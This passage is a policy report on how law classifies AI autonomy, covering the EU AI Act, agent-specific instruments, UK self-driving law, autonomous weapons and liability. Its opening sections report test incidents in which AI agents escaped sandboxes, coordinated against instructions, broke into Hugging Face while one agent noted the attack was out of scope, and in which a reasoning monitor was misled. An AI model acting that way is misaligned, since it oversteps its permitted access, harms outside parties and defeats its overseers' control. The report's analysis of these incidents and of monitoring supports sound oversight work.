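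OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case of overreach. Agents got past the controls isolating them from the internet, exchanged messages although they were meant to work separately, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to test tasks, most of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Another hesitated until a different agent told it to go ahead, and some refused to take part.

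Even here, there is little evidence of goal autonomy. Some of OpenAI's agents appeared to change goals when they stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access that might be useful to the group, but this effort grew out of trying to pass the test. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

### A threshold or poor containment?

Poor containment explains most of what happened in the Anthropic and Google incidents. The models reached the internet through an open path, and Anthropic's models got into outside systems with basic techniques. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, says its design choices played some part in an incident in its own tests.

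OpenAI's case is better evidence for a threshold, because OpenAI had tested its isolation and the agents got round it by combining previously unknown flaws. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American, considers the testing "totally normal" and says the models' capability has changed. A much weaker model would probably have stayed inside. But this threshold depended on how strong one barrier was against one skill, and the agents could have been worse than people at most other work.

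Settings still made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and scaffold of the public ChatGPT product. Training also matters. In Anthropic's replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more advanced models simply become harder to restrain.

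None of the incidents directly tests the step about human judgement, because nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one. Investigators could see what had gone wrong once they examined the records. Of the five abilities in *Control Inversion*, only setting boundaries clearly failed at OpenAI. The company could still shut the agents down, and Fortune (2026) points out that a model nobody could locate or switch off would be a different and harder problem.

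### Using AI to judge AI

The incidents are more informative about whether the judge has to be a person. AI companies already use other models as monitors to review what an agent does and what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong. The company says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor like this works at the agent's speed, which largely solves the problem of the slow chief executive.

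These tests used cases the companies had already studied, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors work. Anthropic ran several kinds of monitor on its incidents, and its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning after the event still missed the Mythos 5 case. It concluded that no one was at risk because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. The monitor had access to all of the reasoning and misjudged it, as the threshold argument predicts people will.

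Part of the remedy may be to show the monitor less context. When Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the evidence without what had come before, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise that a system was real. They were no more intelligent than the agent, but they hadn't read its reasons for carrying on.

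## How do general AI laws classify autonomy?

The European Union's AI Act mentions autonomy in two provisions that affect what it covers: the definition of an AI system, and a list of criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, weighs when it decides whether a model poses a *systemic risk*. Neither provision creates a category for autonomous agents.

### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

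Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This phrase only sets a condition for being covered. It does not increase the duties attached to a system as its autonomy rises, although the wording suggests a scale. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements and treat autonomy as necessary. Adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning in use, is optional because the definition includes only systems that "may" have it.

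Almost any software meets the autonomy condition. The guidelines describe a range from fully manual operation to operation with no human involvement, and exclude only fully manual systems. A system qualifies even if a person has to supply every input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. A chatbot that responds only when asked a question therefore qualifies, as does an expert system that only makes recommendations.

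Inference, a different element of the definition, excludes ordinary software. An AI system must work out from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules people wrote. A simple thermostat therefore falls outside the Act, however long it runs unattended. The Act probably covers the script that pays refund requests under £20, because a language model reads and labels the emails.

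The guidelines also state that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand". If autonomy means acting without human involvement, as recital 12 explains it, the thermostat is a counterexample because it acts this way without inferring anything. The guidelines seem to describe a second property, that nobody has specified the output in advance. Porter and colleagues rate these two properties separately. Their scripted telephone assistant needed little human intervention, although its developers had specified almost everything it did.

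Goal autonomy makes no difference to whether a system is covered, because the definition includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the guidelines, developers encode explicit objectives directly, while implicit ones may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The definition attaches no extra duty to a system whose objectives nobody wrote down.

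Osmond and Jego called the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" a fallacy, but it does little harm in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, because no duty in the Act depends on the level. The wording treats autonomy as a separate scale, but a system needs only some autonomy to meet the definition. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

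### Duties that follow use

Once a system falls under the Act, its duties depend mainly on what people use it for. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk:

- The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent.
- High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing credit and running safety components in transport.
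- Systems with limited risk have duties of openness. A chatbot, for example, has to make clear that it is a machine.
- All other systems have no duties under these rules. When it drafted the law, the Commission estimated that this group would include 85% of AI systems.

Autonomy does not define any of these levels. CV-sorting software is high-risk even when a recruiter makes every hiring decision. Article 6 comes closest to making human involvement a criterion. It exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only do preparatory work. But this exemption depends on how much the system's output affects the decision, which is not quite the same as how freely the system acts.

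The retailer's chatbot from the opening comparison was an AI system from the start and had to identify itself as one. Refunds are not among the listed high-risk uses, so the chatbot would probably have stayed at the same risk level when the firm connected it to payments, removed the clerk's approval and installed a better model. The European Commission says in its FAQ that changes to an AI system have no legal consequences in principle, except for high-risk systems, which may need a new assessment of whether they meet the rules after a substantial modification.

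Autonomy does matter within the high-risk level. The guidelines on the definition call it "an important consideration" when a provider (the company that develops a system) designs human oversight and other safeguards. A high-risk system that runs unattended may need stronger safeguards than one that only advises.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months in sensitive areas such as employment. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, expect the guidelines to influence regulators, although they are not strictly binding.

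### Compute comes first in judging systemic risk

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models inside most agents. It treats these models as components that become AI systems when someone adds parts such as a user interface. Providers whose models pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can be classified as posing a systemic risk.

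Along one route, a model qualifies because it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it has them when

$$C > 10^{25}$$

where *C* is the total number of floating-point operations, or basic calculations, used in training. Along the other route, the Commission designates a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, and this is where autonomy returns.

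SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with measures of size: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the amount of training computation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. In its answers on agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use could be decisive. But no score on either is enough by itself, because the recital calls for an overall assessment.

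Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it only as a system that answers questions. The presumption applies without anyone having to consider the model's autonomy. Another company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations and trains its model to run long software tasks with many tools. This model is below the threshold, so it avoids the classification unless testing shows high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. Autonomy can therefore be a reason to classify a model that the compute rule misses, but only after someone at the Commission decides to examine it.

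The compute line is a threshold, but it differs from the threshold view of autonomy. It measures training compute, which is an input to capability, and Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not with people. The rule also doesn't imply that autonomy changes in kind above 10²⁵ operations. Aguirre's scheme is much closer to the threshold view because it combines autonomy with expert-level performance.

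It is also unclear what the autonomy of a *model* means. Operational autonomy is a property of a deployment, so an official assessing a model apart from any deployment would have to ask how well it could work unsupervised in a suitable scaffold, which is a question about capability. "Autonomy" therefore refers to a system's design in Article 3(1) and to something closer to a model's ability in Annex XIII. Zheng and colleagues put these two properties on separate scales.

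### The Commission's answer on agents

The Commission states in its answers to frequently asked questions that agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act", because the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system as well. The Commission writes "typically" because the Act does not define agents and people use the term for different things.

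The answers describe an agent, at minimum, as something that receives input from its environment, processes it and takes actions that may affect that environment, for example by calling a software function. This is broader than this report's definition of an AI agent because it requires neither a goal nor several steps, so the refund script might qualify.

Several existing rules then apply. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require safeguards in an agent's design. An agent that talks to people or generates content must meet the transparency rules, and one with a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk rules. Providers of models with systemic risk must consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage that risk, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do this.

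This approach avoids the boundary disputes of the subclass view. A company does not need to know whether its refund script is an agent, only whether it is an AI system and what it is for. But it can be hard to say what a general-purpose agent is for. The Act relies on a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider has in mind. An agent with a web browser could book a flight and then rank job applicants, and its provider may have had neither task specifically in mind. The legally relevant uses may become clear only after users give it instructions. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

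### Instruments written for agents

Other governments have written documents specifically about agents. Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Pennsylvania State University, compared thirteen instruments in a working paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). Backer defines agentic AI as systems capable of "sustained, multi-step, tool-using autonomous action". Some of the instruments cover only these systems, while others cover AI in general.

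| Issued by | Instrument | Type | Main purpose, in Backer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Binding law | Protecting fundamental rights |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | Voluntary framework | Market integrity |
| China | Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents | Government opinions | Socialist modernisation, coordinated by party and state |
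| Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners | Advisory on careful adoption of agentic AI services | Security guidance | Cybersecurity |
| Canada | Treasury Board guide | Guidance for government employees | Bureaucratic accountability |
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy | Development strategy | Development and narrower gaps in capability |
| United States | Orders and memoranda from two presidents | Executive action | Market sovereignty and national security |

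Backer finds that these texts share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, but that the words serve different purposes in each. For a bank's trading agent, for example, officials concerned with market integrity might use "oversight" to mean that someone watches for trades that distort prices, while security officials might want someone to check which accounts the agent can enter. The bank could satisfy one group and fail the other without changing how autonomous the agent is.

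Singapore and China take the subclass view in deciding what to cover, because each has written an instrument for agents as a group. This still allows for degrees within the group, as in *ASTELD*. Backer's own definition is similar, since tool use is either present or absent, while "sustained" action can range from a minute to a month.

Treating agents as a separate class does not necessarily mean regulating them more strictly. The full title of China's document includes both the "standardized application" and the "innovative development" of intelligent agents, so promoting them is part of its purpose. Singapore's framework is voluntary. The AI Act has no category for agents but can impose binding duties and fines on the companies that make them. Anyone who proposes a new legal class because agents are dangerous would still have to show that its duties would be stronger than those that already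 apply.

The OECD combines two of the views. Its 2026 work treats agents as a kind of AI system under its existing definition, but it also grades their autonomy, as in the separate-scale view. It uses the whole scale, while the AI Act, which defines AI systems almost identically, uses only the bottom of the scale.

Backer suggests that so many instruments appearing at nearly the same time may show a shared recognition that existing frameworks do not deal adequately with agents. The list only partly supports this, because it includes the AI Act, which took effect before most of the others and does not define agents, and the Commission maintains that the Act's definitions are sufficient. The documents written only for agents are better evidence that some governments saw a gap.

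He also worries that officials who start by using agents to help them govern might end up letting the agents govern. This concern comes closest to the threshold view, and he thinks none of the instruments handles it adequately. For example, an agent might at first summarise benefit claims for a caseworker and later decide them. That would be a change in kind for the claimant, who would no longer have a person to persuade. But it wouldn't require human-level performance, since a ministry could hand the decisions to a poor system to save money.

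### Do the EU's powers reach a model in testing?

The testing incidents of 2026 were the first serious challenge to the Commission's position. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission holds that providers of advanced models must deal with systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

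On that reading, it doesn't matter that OpenAI and Anthropic were only testing. Lawyers dispute this reading on two grounds. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the AI Act as product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". He told Soares that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also believe the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach.

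Article 2 exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they had planned a simulation and that the agents reached real systems by accident. The Commission could answer that the harm was real whatever they had planned. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of preventing harm, but the companies have a reasonable argument from the structure of the law, and a court may have to decide.

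If the powers do apply, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able since 2 August 2026 to obtain access to models, run its own evaluations, require safeguards and order a model off the EU market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

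Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests to developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages.

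Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would get around the exemption. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

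Even people who think the powers apply disagree about how useful they are. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers but must give the AI Office more political backing, resources and expertise. He also wants clearer rules, backed by fines, to deter companies from acting irresponsibly. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider facing a market restriction can say it has already shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested holding companies to their commitments in the code of practice, and perhaps requiring them to cut off internet access until they have solved a safety problem.

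This dispute is about when the law begins to apply, so creating a legal class of autonomous agents would not settle it. The systems in the tests had scaffolds and tools and worked unsupervised for long periods, which made them agents by nearly any definition. A rule for "autonomous agents placed on the market" would leave the same uncertainty. A duty that began when a developer measured a dangerous capability could apply before a model is released. So could one that began when a developer first connected a model to tools, if lawmakers wrote it to cover testing.

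### Proposals for highly autonomous systems

On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group proposed giving autonomy more weight than the AI Act does. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They would let lower-risk applications develop faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse".

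If lawmakers took the word "or" literally, an agent could need stronger safeguards because it was highly autonomous, even if its use was not on the Act's high-risk list. New duties might then apply to the retailer's refund agent when the clerk stopped approving payments. Listing reversibility separately matches Safin and Balta's argument that an action can be hard to undo no matter who approved it. The advisers thus follow the separate-scale view, but the statement's summary does not set the level at which a deployment becomes "highly" autonomous, which a law would need to do.

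More human oversight may also offer less protection than it seems to. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a US non-profit, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees software that ranks applicants. The clerk may change any placement but has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left out. The clerk therefore lets the software's ranking settle nearly every case, even though it is officially only advice, much as Anthropic's inattentive testers let dangerous commands through.

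Britain's proposal comes closer to the threshold view. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office). He warned that AI might reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

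The tipping point is a threshold, but it combines one particular capability with operational autonomy, since it depends on AI research proceeding without people. A system could cross it while remaining worse than people at most other work, and a more capable system could stay below it if engineers still directed each step. The principle of human control has no threshold, since it would apply to a refund agent as much as to a self-improving one. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the proposal does not yet define which systems it covers or what keeping control would require.

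## Where do vehicle and weapons rules draw the line for autonomy?

Autonomy matters more in road traffic law and weapons rules than in the AI Act. In both fields, special duties can apply because people have stopped doing something while a machine works, such as watching the road or choosing targets. Neither test requires general intelligence, although a car must drive well before its owner may stop watching the road.

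### The driving levels

Engineers usually classify driving automation using levels defined by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Each level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can change levels several times in a single trip.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
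| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road and corrects the car when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam | May look away, but has to take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and gets itself to safety if something goes wrong | Nothing while the feature is on |
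| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

At level 3, the person can stop watching the road but must be in the driver's seat to respond when the car meets a problem it can't handle. At level 4, the car has to reach a minimal risk state, such as a stop at the roadside, without help. Level 5 increases the car's generality by widening the range of roads and weather it can handle, but doesn't change the person's role.

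The levels also don't measure how well a car drives. A slow campus shuttle that often stops unnecessarily may be level 4, while a motorway system that needs correcting only once a year is level 2 if someone has to keep watching it.

### Britain's single test

British law does not use these numbered levels. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". This definition does not depend on how well the vehicle drives, and it puts the line roughly between levels 2 and 3.

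Skill matters when a company wants permission to put such a car on the road. Ministers can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously with acceptable safety and an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. They must judge safety by a published statement of principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved that statement and it is in effect.

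The Act sets a human-level standard that is unusually clear, because it names both the people and the task. But unlike the threshold view in Aguirre's scheme, where expert-level performance adds duties, the Act lets the person in the car stop supervising once the car matches good drivers.

Each authorisation names an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps meeting the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. The authorisation also classifies each self-driving feature as "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". A user-in-charge feature can handle only part of a journey, so it needs a person in the car, according to the law firm SHMA's briefing *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. A no-user-in-charge feature doesn't need one, and the Act allows ministers to license operators who would detect and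 deal with problems during those trips.

### One crash, two drivers in law

Suppose a woman is reading a novel in her car on a motorway, with her hands off the wheel and her feet off the pedals. A van ahead brakes hard, and her car reacts too late and hits it, injuring the van's driver.

If the car was running ordinary driver assistance, she was the driver. The car was steering and keeping its distance, but she was supposed to be watching the road. The police could prosecute her for careless or even dangerous driving, and the injured man could claim against her for negligence. He might also have a claim against the manufacturer if the system was defective, but a defect would not excuse her reading.

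Now suppose she had engaged an authorised user-in-charge feature on a motorway that the authorisation covered. The UK Parliament defined a user-in-charge as someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. She could read her novel, but she would still be responsible for matters unrelated to the driving, such as taking an uninsured car onto the road.

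Investigators could demand documents and interviews from the authorised self-driving entity to find out why the car braked late, and the company would commit an offence if it failed to supply the information. If the car had committed a traffic infraction or no longer met the test, ministers could suspend or withdraw its authorisation. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so losing it could stop thousands of other owners from using the feature. An older law, from 2018, governs compensation. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm.

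The car might instead have asked her to take over shortly before it reached the van. If she had taken over, she would have become the driver again, and the immunity would not have covered her driving from then on. Where a car relies on such requests, the government must set requirements meant to make them noticeable and give the person time to prepare. The car should keep driving safely in the meantime and respond safely if the person never takes over. That is more than SAE requires at level 3, where the person is the fallback.

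The woman did the same thing in both versions of the crash, but her legal position was completely different. Better software alone would not have made that difference, because without an authorisation she would still have been the driver in law, even if her car had been good enough to pass the test.

### An autonomy scale for agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a 2024 machine-learning workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, used the Act as a model for AI agents. It proposed an "autonomy scale" to help lawyers decide who should be liable when an agent causes harm. The Interface brief develops this scale into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At level 5, it decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and its developers bear more of the liability. "Developers" here includes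 both the model's builder and the scaffold's supplier, because a victim would struggle to work out which was responsible.

The brief is inconsistent about the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but in the main text users remain "in charge" through level 3 and the shift comes at level 4. A court using the scale would need to know which is right, because many disputes would involve agents that work alone for a while and then check in with the user.

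The brief also describes British law as allocating responsibility by levels of autonomy. But the 2024 Act has only a yes-or-no test and two modes of operation, so it supports a single handover of responsibility better than it supports a five-step scale. The proposed levels also measure more than autonomy, because they depend on how broad the agent's tasks are and which tools and environments it can reach, as well as on who decides when and how it acts. An agent could move up a level because it gained access to the web, even if its user still checked every step. Porter and colleagues objected to combining several properties in one number for much the same reason.

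A harder problem for the analogy is that driving is one task in a bounded setting. The Act can define "control" simply as control of the vehicle's motion. Ministers can test a car for particular roads and conditions and compare it with millions of licensed drivers who do the same job under the same traffic rules. A general agent might answer a complaint, change a database and book a flight in the same hour. It isn't obvious which competent person it should match, or what the equivalent of taking the wheel would be. The brief doesn't settle that last question, or what should count as a request for the user to take over.

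The missing authorisation matters just as much. The woman reading on the motorway could rely on the government's judgment that her car was safe enough to drive unsupervised, but someone who gives an agent control of a bank account has no such assurance. The brief acknowledges this, and warns that if less control always meant less liability, people might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, believing they would not be liable. It would therefore keep users responsible for choosing and deploying agents carefully. That is sensible, but the scheme then differs somewhat from the Act, because the user of an unsupervised agent would still carry some of the risk.

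The analogy works better for an agent whose owner has deliberately limited what it can do. A regulator could test a refund agent that handles one shop's complaints and can pay out no more than £20 at a time, compare it with experienced clerks, and name a company to answer for it. The more an agent resembles a general assistant, the less of this a regulator could do. There is also little evidence yet that the vehicle rules work. When the brief appeared in April 2025, no self-driving vehicles were in use on British roads under the Act, so nobody could say whether its rules made companies more careful or got victims paid faster.

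### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The best-known official definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD). Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this definition is almost unchanged from the one in the 2012 version, which the 2023 directive replaced. The newer text drops "human" before "operator", which makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

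The definition also covers weapons that pick their own targets while an operator supervises and can override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. This definition is broader than the British rule for cars, under which a car isn't travelling autonomously while someone watches the road, ready to brake.

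The two rules differ largely because they have different purposes. The British test determines when a driver may look away, so it has to consider whether someone needs to watch. The American definition helps determine which weapons need a special review by senior officials, and an officer who has two seconds to stop a gun may be a weak safeguard. Supervision can still affect whether a weapon needs that review. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, noted that the 2023 directive exempts some supervised weapons if they protect unmanned vehicles and fire at equipment rather than people.

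A weapon needs very little intelligence to meet the American definition. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object and its computer uses fast arithmetic to compare the object's speed and course with set criteria. If they match, the gun fires unless someone stops it.

A landmine is simpler still. A soldier arms it and leaves, and months later a pressure plate sets it off without anyone deciding that it should explode then. It is debatable whether a mine "selects" its target, but the directive excludes mines by name, along with unguided munitions, according to the scope quoted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. That exclusion would hardly have been necessary if the directive's definition clearly left out simple devices.

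By contrast, software that searches thousands of satellite images and recommends what to bomb is not an autonomous weapon under the directive as long as a person decides whether to attack, even if that person approves each recommendation in a few seconds. The inattention of Anthropic's testers shows that such approval may be a weak safeguard.

### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in much the same way. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported in August that the ICRC and the UN want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those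 whose effects their operators cannot predict.

Neither ban depends on how intelligent a weapon is, though the one on unpredictable weapons could affect sophisticated machines more, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field may be harder to predict than one with fixed rules. But a very simple weapon that goes off whenever something heavy enough passes can also be unpredictable.

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, working together, that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without intervention by a human operator.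 The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's version "workable and principled".

The international lawyer Aurel Sari is less satisfied. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that improves a missile battery's aim but isn't needed for it to fire. The final text drops that requirement. If a drone's camera sends pictures to a computer, which picks a target and passes its position to a launcher that fires, the combination might be an autonomous weapon even though no single part is, and the camera might be replaced by another a week later. Because the text refers to what a combination is *capable* of, Sari thinks a sensor could count as part of a weapon just because it could supply data to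 one. The sensor's owner might then have to put it through the legal review that the laws of war require for new weapons. The experts' chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

The drafts also separated operational autonomy from goal autonomy, without using those terms. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the same group, a weapon could count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so it didn't need goals of its own. The draft called on states to prevent goal autonomy by ensuring that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use.

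The experts' agreement was fragile. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but opposed new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control such weapons. Turkey said for the record that it considered the description open to later revision, according to another United Nations transcript.

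The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

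Governments mainly disagreed about whether the existing laws of war are enough and whether new rules should be binding. Governments on opposite sides of both questions had already accepted a description of autonomous weapons that set no minimum level of intelligence.

### Scharre's three dimensions

The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original American directive in 2012, explained the revised version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). In his wider work on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes three dimensions of autonomy: the task people hand to the machine, their relationship to it while it performs the task, and the sophistication of the machine's decisions. Each can change without the others changing.

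| Machine | Task handed over | Person's role while it works | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Exploding when something triggers it | None | Very low |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Finding and shooting down missiles | Can stop it | Modest |
| Software that recommends targets | Searching images | Decides whether to attack | High |
| Motorway driver assistance | Steering and controlling speed | Watches and corrects | High |
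| Driverless taxi | All the driving on permitted roads | None | High |

Sophistication alone does not determine how the law classifies these machines. The old naval gun counts as an autonomous weapon, while the far more sophisticated targeting software does not. The driver assistance system and the taxi might run much of the same code, but only the taxi travels autonomously under the British test.

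The task matters as much as the person's role. An anti-personnel mine is about as simple as a thermostat, and both can work for months with nobody involved, but most countries have banned the mines by treaty. Lawmakers can therefore set the legal threshold for autonomy at the point where people stop watching or deciding, regardless of the machine's intelligence, and base the duties on what the machine could do in their absence.

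## Does the classification change who is liable or whether an AI can be a legal person?

British regulators say a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, however autonomous the agent is. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four of them: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which shop, book and organise things for individuals.

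### The business that uses the agent

The four regulators' earlier DRCF paper on the future of agents acknowledges that agents differ in how autonomous they are. But according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the regulators will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence, and a firm's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomous the agent is.

When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that such agents are subject to the same consumer protection rules as any other product. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued similar guidance that month, as News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reported. If a shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer, the shop can be liable, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else.

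Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, quotes CMA research as finding that greater autonomy in agents "also brings greater responsibility". This is consistent with the position above if autonomy affects how much a business has to do, and not which business has to do it. The retailer in the opening comparison remained responsible when it stopped asking a clerk to approve refunds. But nobody would catch a mistaken payment before it went out, so the retailer needed better testing and perhaps a lower limit on each refund.

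In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) recounts that the tribunal rejected this argument. The airline was liable even though most definitions would not count the chatbot as an agent, since it only gave information.

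### Duties of result and duties of care

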